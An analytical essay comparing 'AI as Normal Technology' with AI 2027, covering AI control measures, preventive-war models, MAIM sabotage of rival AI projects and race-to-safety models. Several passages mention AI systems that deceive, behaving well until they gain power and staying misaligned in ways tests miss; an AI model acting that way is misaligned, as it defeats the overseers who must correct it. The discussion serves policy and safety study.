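"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to their old buildings. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

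Products also take longer to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease.

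Even a free product that anyone can start using immediately spreads more slowly than it seems to. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that labour productivity rose by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used it.

### Many developers and even more deployers

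Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that a single winner is unlikely, although they don't forecast how many frontier developers there will be. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead seems decisive because the leader can quickly turn it into power. If adoption and adaptation take decades, rivals can catch up before a laboratory lead has much effect on the wider world. Rivals can also use the code, data and training methods that many organizations publish. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months.

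There would be many more deployers than developers. Much of the knowledge in a hospital or law firm is unwritten, and many organizations won't share sensitive data, so each sector has to learn separately how to use AI. Thousands of institutions then decide how much to let it do. One company could still supply the AI to all of them, which Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to prevent. The many-developer world they describe is therefore partly a recommendation.

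### Capability, power and work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its environment. Humans today, for example, are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue that for people to lose control, capable systems must first gain power. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent that, so they try to align powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

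Nuclear plants already use narrow automated tools for jobs that need superhuman speed, while people control the plant as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor favor audits, monitors that alert a person when something looks wrong, actions that people can reverse, and systems with access only to what their task requires. They prefer these safeguards to having a person approve every AI action because, like Gwern Branwen, they think the reviewer would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

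"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory workers made a similar shift from manual labour to supervising machines. Truck drivers already do a lot besides driving, such as checking the temperature of food, inspecting the vehicle and dealing with customers, and much of this is harder to automate than motorway driving.

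If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions would still need most people, and the central premise of gradual disempowerment would be wrong. They expect market forces to preserve this need, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But a company corrects errors only if it notices them and they cost it money. In Christiano's stories, the automated firms look excellent by every measure their owners can check.

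### Five kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most companies to have good reasons to prevent accidents, and regulation to deal with the rest. They worry more about arms races, in which careless companies outcompete careful ones. Such races were common in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo expanded cautiously and pulled ahead, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and shut down. Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to a car. Some uses of AI will probably resemble self-driving cars in this respect, and others social media.

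"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have less reason to race, because a country that uses unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, the essay leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't cover Critch's flash war or preventive war.

Misuse is hard to stop inside the model because the model often lacks the context to recognise it. A phisher and a marketer, for example, can ask for the same persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They also think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

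Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, as Christiano's influence-seekers do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Their answer depends on those methods keeping up with the systems they are used on.

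The last group, systemic harms, matters most if AI is a normal technology. It includes inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. The Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring similar harms in capitalist societies. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Their remedies include stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

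"AI as Normal Technology" also concedes that market discipline might not restrain a very large company, which could "take down civilization with it" before going out of business. For example, a single AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could accidentally destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The paper treats that concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

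### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. They argue that these limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The limits could also leave most applications relying on a few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

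Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be. Promoting competition and open models is riskier because, as they acknowledge, it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Measures against superintelligence, on the other hand, concentrate power. They recommend promoting competition cautiously and being ready to change course, though their ability to do so would be limited because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

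### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a member of the *AI 2027* team, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

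Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that most such uses are fairly mundane. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

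These figures measure such different things that we can't use them to determine how fast doctors are adopting AI. But the adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military, so Alexander's argument doesn't require everyone to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI. The original essay doesn't discuss the military, and we can infer little about these three adopters from its evidence on hospitals and factories.

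Alexander also doubts that experience has to accumulate slowly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from its data wouldn't need two decades. This is a good argument about learning, but it doesn't account for institutional delays. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

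Alexander accepts that audits and access limits can work while AI is close to human level. For more capable AI, he compares using them to using a good password against a foreign intelligence service. Agencies that face such enemies also check their own staff's loyalty, and alignment research tries to do roughly the same for AI.

Alexander also doubts that misalignment is speculative in a way that nuclear war is not. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Those estimates rest on personal judgment, as estimates of misalignment risk do. He seems right that uncertainty about whether a risk is real is a poor reason to set it aside. Narayanan and Kapoor would address misalignment with general defences, but these might not stop an AI far more capable than the defenders.

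### Common ground and later changes

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal at all. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think laboratory work alone cannot produce it, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

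Both sides also accepted that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. This weakens the paperclip argument that bad systems would fail early tests, and makes the essay's case depend more on controls. Both want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis but clarified its scope. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that readers could accept their economic argument without their safety argument, and that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI and broadly accepts its economics, but he thinks the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify government limits on what companies release.

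In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Protection from misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. This exposes a tension in their view, because slow adoption also affects defenders. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for patient care may take just as long to adopt it for computer security. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

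### Tests of the thesis

By the spring of 2026 the economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thompson accepted their economics because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation, such as radiology. These figures don't count against *AI 2027*, though, because its authors had agreed in the joint statement that AI would spread gradually through the economy until strong AGI arrived.

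The joint statement was less accurate about AI agents. Both sides had expected that AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods until strong AGI arrived. Six months later, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted the experiment as more evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

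In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. This defence supports their economic argument better than their safety argument, because people have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for longer.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits everyone's accuracy and that good human teams are already close to that limit. Alexander saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. He argued that someone writing in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at that of the best individual forecasters, yet better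 forecasters surpassed both.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limit can move, for example when polling improves. They claim that huge amounts of computation give AI a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost all the accuracy available. AI should level off near these teams' accuracy if they are right, and pull well ahead if Alexander is. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect advances in AI to improve the human teams, so a fair test has to specify which tools the teams may use.

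The original essay makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider one study of AI persuasion weak evidence on this point, because people had nothing to lose in some of its tests and little to lose in others, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. Someone might readily give up the bonus and still refuse to do anything dangerous.

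## The United States, China and the risk of preventive war

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. This danger exists mainly between powers that are close to equal, because a dominant power has no rival to fear and its weaker neighbours would probably lose if they attacked. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that new technology takes decades to change a society, a country gains little from being a few months ahead in the laboratory, and its rivals have little reason to fight over the lead, though governments may not believe this.

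### Why a declining state might attack

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two equally strong states want a province worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, while an even split would give each 50.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war despite its costs. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to keep sharing a disputed province fairly, but once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore fight now, even though both states would prefer a binding promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same problem behind several kinds of war and traced it to large, rapid shifts in power.

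A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, and a war would give the winner all of it forever. The declining state's chance of winning is *p* now and *q* next year. War costs it *c*, and *d* is how much it values next year's benefit compared with this year's, so the whole benefit forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. It attacks when

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

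The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most the declining state could get from peace. The rising state could hand over the entire benefit this year, but from next year it need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is nothing if fighting would no longer be worthwhile.

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the state attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, peace is worth up to 5.05, so the state doesn't attack. At *c* = 5.5, fighting is worth only 0.5, so the state never attacks, however weak it expects to become.

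In this model, the cost of war, *c*, has little effect on the decision to attack until it reaches 5, and at or above that level the state never attacks. Raising *c* from 1 to 4.9 only lowers the critical value of *q* from about 0.54 to 0.50, because it also raises the cost of a later war. The cost of a nuclear war would presumably be well above 5, which may be the main reason nuclear powers have not fought preventive wars against one another.

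Among other simplifications, the model assumes that both states know *p* and *q* exactly, that nobody makes mistakes, and that there are no allies. The declining state can choose only peace or all-out war, not sabotage. The model also treats ending up with nothing as the worst possible outcome, which may be badly wrong for superintelligence. Suppose that being at a superintelligent rival's mercy is worth −5, whether the state gets there by losing a war or by waiting. At *c* = 5.5, fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.5. If the state would have no chance next year, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so it attacks, even at a cost that ruled out war before.

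### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), tries to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

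The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back from attacking because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the target is the rival's AI project. The methods escalate, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with training data, for example, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

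This stays stable only if each side knows roughly what the other is building and can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They also recommend keeping large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and eventually letting inspectors verify what happens inside them. Heavily fortifying data centres would be destabilizing, because rivals might attack before the work was finished. *AI 2040* includes a related idea called mutually assured compute destruction.

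It isn't clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, treats it as a prediction and doubts that the balance would hold. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the urge to sabotage will exist whatever anyone recommends, and that their proposals would make sabotage less chaotic.

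### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

A state can deter only the projects it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that tracking a rival's progress is harder than the strategy assumes, and that sudden advances could catch a government off guard.

Buildings are fairly easy to observe. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. But such images can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, or whether the engineers have found a much better algorithm, so a state needs spies or inspectors to find out.

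Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that most AI labs have such weak security that a capable state can find out what the labs are doing. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the problem. But MAIM relies on good intelligence more than most strategies do, and a lab that improves its security to prevent theft also becomes harder for a nervous rival to watch.

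*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the basic description of the rivalry but objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research and development fully autonomously rather than assisting human researchers. They add that deterrence doesn't always need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

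The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the American grid failed. AI research may become autonomous one task at a time, as Drexler expected, and there may be no specific day when a lab crosses the line. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could also be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years. If a recursion proved faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line with a wider safety margin.

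### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford also questions how effective sabotage would be. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places and move a training run to other data centres, and its researchers remember their methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the chips are quite dispersed, even if the buildings are conspicuous. The research group measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By its median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. The Horinger site has about 81,000, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 for another site in Inner Mongolia.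 Destroying both would have eliminated only about a tenth of China's capacity at that time. To cripple Chinese AI, an attacker would need to hit many sites or cut off the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, which seems a better reply than the one about large buildings.

Even effective sabotage might not deter states from racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), points out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

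Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A better reply is that if the threat applies only to a recursion, a state can avoid attack by giving up that one method while keeping its data centres and the rest of its AI industry. It would then lose much less by backing down than by being attacked. This works only if the attacker can see that the recursion has stopped.

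Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government might strike too early because it had misread its rival's progress, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. But both governments could sincerely believe they were defending themselves. If an attack on a power station next to a data centre cuts off power to hospitals, the country attacked may not see it as a limited act. Agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance would help, though the two sides could still disagree about which rung they were on.

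### What strategic studies have found

The most relevant study is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, which sets out the variables that make preventive wars more or less likely and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the study in *Import AI 430* as finding that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed also seems wrong.

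Another RAND paper, reposted by an Argentine defence university as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that uncertainty could either make preventive action especially tempting to leaders or discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they can't judge.

The earlier model suggests that the attacker's losses, *c*, may decide which happens. Suppose there is some chance that the rival's AI will leave the declining state with no hope of winning, and otherwise nothing changes. With *p* = 0.6, the state attacks if that chance is above about 11% when *c* = 1, or above about 44% when *c* = 4. Leaders may therefore be cautious about starting a war on a suspicion but willing to approve a secret cyberattack. If so, states would use the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder much more than the higher ones, and the danger would come mainly from how the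 victim responded.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the argument that China would sabotage an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). It lists reasons for and against each premise, the first being that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. It treats each country as a single decision-maker. According to the paper, this assumption fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the important choices, but Washington would probably take a larger role if China started attacking.

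Other studies model the race. In a RAND model, each state decides whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks it perceives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games, eventually adding dangers that build up and threaten everyone, such as misuse and misalignment. Cooperation can become possible once states share such a risk, but the shared risk also gives a state a stronger reason to attack a rival that won't cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to alarm even allies.

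Role-playing games also provide some evidence. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies during an imagined period of AI progress. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. They reported that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These findings rest on the organizers' observations rather than a controlled comparison, and players may take risks that a president wouldn't. The exercises behind *AI 2027* helped shape its scenario, so they can't also serve as a test of it.

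Experts disagree about when the danger is greatest. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection to which Fearon contributed, discusses whether the worst period is the ambiguous one before AGI or the fast race itself. It also considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive weapons. If it mainly spread weapons, attacking one rival's data centres would be less useful, because the threat would no longer come from a single place.

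Some researchers would rather make falling behind less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, and on countering new weapons that AI makes possible. In the model, this raises *q*. A state that expects to be able to defend itself next year has less reason to attack now, and its rival doesn't have to promise anything. The strategy would fail if superintelligence could overcome any defence, and MAIM's supporters think MAIM is necessary because they assume it could.

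### A wide gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the Horinger data centre at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Tennessee site is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The figures for the two sites imply that Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

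The gap could widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as all of China will make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The largest sites may become less unequal, however, because the Ulanqab site is due to triple in size by late 2027.

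Epoch AI found, using its own index of AI capabilities, that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### Does a wide gap make an attack more likely?

In the model, a state that is already far behind doesn't attack. With *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, a state whose chance of winning is 20% or less is better off accepting peace, even if it expects to have no chance next year. If computing power were the same as military power, a gap as wide as the present one would make preventive war less likely.

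But computing power is better evidence of *q* than of *p*. China's nuclear weapons, navy and hackers don't depend much on how many AI chips it has, so its present strength is far greater than its share of the world's computing power. Its future strength might depend heavily on those chips, particularly if AI begins to do most AI research and the country with seven times as many chips can run seven times as many AI researchers. A country in that position is strong now but has reason to expect a steep decline, which is when the model predicts an attack. DeepCent in *AI 2027* is in a similar position, only two months behind but with far fewer chips.

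A wide computing gap therefore probably makes preventive war more tempting until the leader turns its advantage into military power, and less tempting afterwards. The danger also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they think AI will spread slowly, or that they can always copy an American advance within a few months, they won't see the computing gap as a reason for war.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they no longer had any hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Stopping theft and smuggling would increase the American lead, but it would also leave rivals with fewer options short of an attack and make them more desperate.

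China has at least one economic reason to be careful. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions, so a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would probably hurt China's economy more.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about these risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). They also established a regular dialogue, which the American official statement calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one calls an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters little, since the Trump administration now uses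 "superintelligence" as its name for AI in general.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Before the meeting, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

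These measures could help prevent a war that starts by accident, such as Critch's flash war. They would do much less to address the commitment problem, in which neither side misunderstands the other. Beijing won't learn from a channel for reporting accidents whether an American lab is close to a recursion, and the channel won't stop Washington from using the results. Even for accidents, the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

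The United States is also trying to increase its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China has an interest in rules that would slow the leader, so Xi's position isn't necessarily more generous than Trump's. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

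## Whether more developers means less safety

A race to build advanced AI can end in disaster even without a war if each developer takes less care to finish before the others. The standard model of this danger comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In most versions of the model, adding developers reduces safety. Later models with different assumptions don't always produce this result.

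### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

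A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

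*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.4. If the leader tried 0.6, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but competition from the runner-up determines its level of safety.

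Now suppose that capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and that *e* = 1. The *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the leader is ahead by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. With *e* = 1, that is also its average safety. The risk of disaster is therefore 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. This matches the paper's general formula for public capabilities,

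risk = 1 − *μ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1))

where *μ* is the highest possible capability. (The formula has an extra term when *μ* is larger than *e*.)

In this example, the first rival adds most of the risk, raising it from 0 to 67%. The next three add only 17 percentage points altogether. A lone team's risk is 0 because it has no reason to cut corners and the model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. But if nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, a lone team could fail even if it went slowly.

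### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. These teams all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins. With five teams, each wins one time in five, so it has less reason to be careful than it would with fewer rivals.

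If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take the risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two sets of parameter values. In the first, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. In the second, capability matters five times as much and enmity is lower.

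| What teams know | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | Five teams | *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams makes the race safer in one narrow case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. A reckless team can then win only if all the others are weak too, which is rarely true of five teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that splitting up existing teams to take advantage of this would require making them forget one another's capabilities. In most cases they would rather encourage teams to merge, though merging also concentrates power, a danger their model leaves out.

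The table also shows how information can raise the risk. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. But public information can also reveal that the teams are far apart, so the leader can take fewer risks. For example, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

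Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score has only a better chance of winning,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Races are usually safer when *m* is low, because cutting corners then gains a state less. Publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is high. In one of their examples the change comes at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

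They point out that the public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry to launch its own satellite, while South Africa's secret nuclear program didn't set off a race with its rivals. Both examples show how information affects the speed of a race, but they provide little evidence of how information affects safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state's care only partly protects everyone, so each has less reason to be careful. When neither state knows its capability, both projects count equally towards the risk, and *e* = 1, each state chooses half as much safety as before. They studied only two states, but the incentive to be safe would presumably be even weaker if the risk depended on ten projects.

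### The chance that one team is careless

The teams in these models work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of teams that tend to copy whatever has worked best for others. Unsafe teams spend nothing on precautions and advance faster, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its own gains.

Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the final prize is far larger than anything the teams earn along the way. If every team is unsafe, they finish 1.5 times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *p*. They would all do better if they were all safe when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is true when *p* is above 33%.

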